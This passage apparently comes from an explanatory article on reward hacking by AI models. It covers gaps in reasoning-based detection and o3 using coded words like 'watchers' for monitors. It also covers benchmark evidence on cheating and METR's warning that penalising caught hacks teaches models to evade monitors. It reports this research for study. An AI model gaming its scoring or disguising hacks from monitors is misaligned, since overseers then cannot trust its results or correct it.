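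A model's written reasoning helps reveal hacks, but it is incomplete. Rogero cites a benchmark in which only 72% of hacks came with an explicit rationale. Even when a model writes about oversight, readers can miss it. OpenAI found that o3 had begun to use words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be grading or monitoring it. Spotting these words took extensive reading by hand.

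Missed failures would make the observed success rate too high, and missed successes would make it too low. If Anthropic overlooked 46 failed attempts on BrowseComp, the true rate was 2 in 64, or about 3%. If it overlooked four successful ones, the true rate was 6 in 22, or about 27%. Either is possible, so the observed rate of one in nine is only a rough guide to how often a partial model is good enough.

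Published cases are also not a random sample. METR concentrated on o3 because it had many examples from that model, and Anthropic picked its two cases from April to illustrate a phenomenon it considered rare. There is no clear trend for predicting what stronger models will do. Rogero notes that more capable models, apart from the Claude models, generally cheated more on ImpossibleBench, but SpecBench found less hacking among more capable models.

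A fall in the number of detected hacks would be hard to interpret too. Developers can train a model against hacking by penalising whatever a monitor catches, but METR warns that this also rewards the model for hacking in ways the monitor misses. METR suggests that when a monitor catches a hack, developers should fix the flaw in the scoring code instead of punishing the model. The exploit then no longer earns any reward, so the model gains nothing by disguising it.
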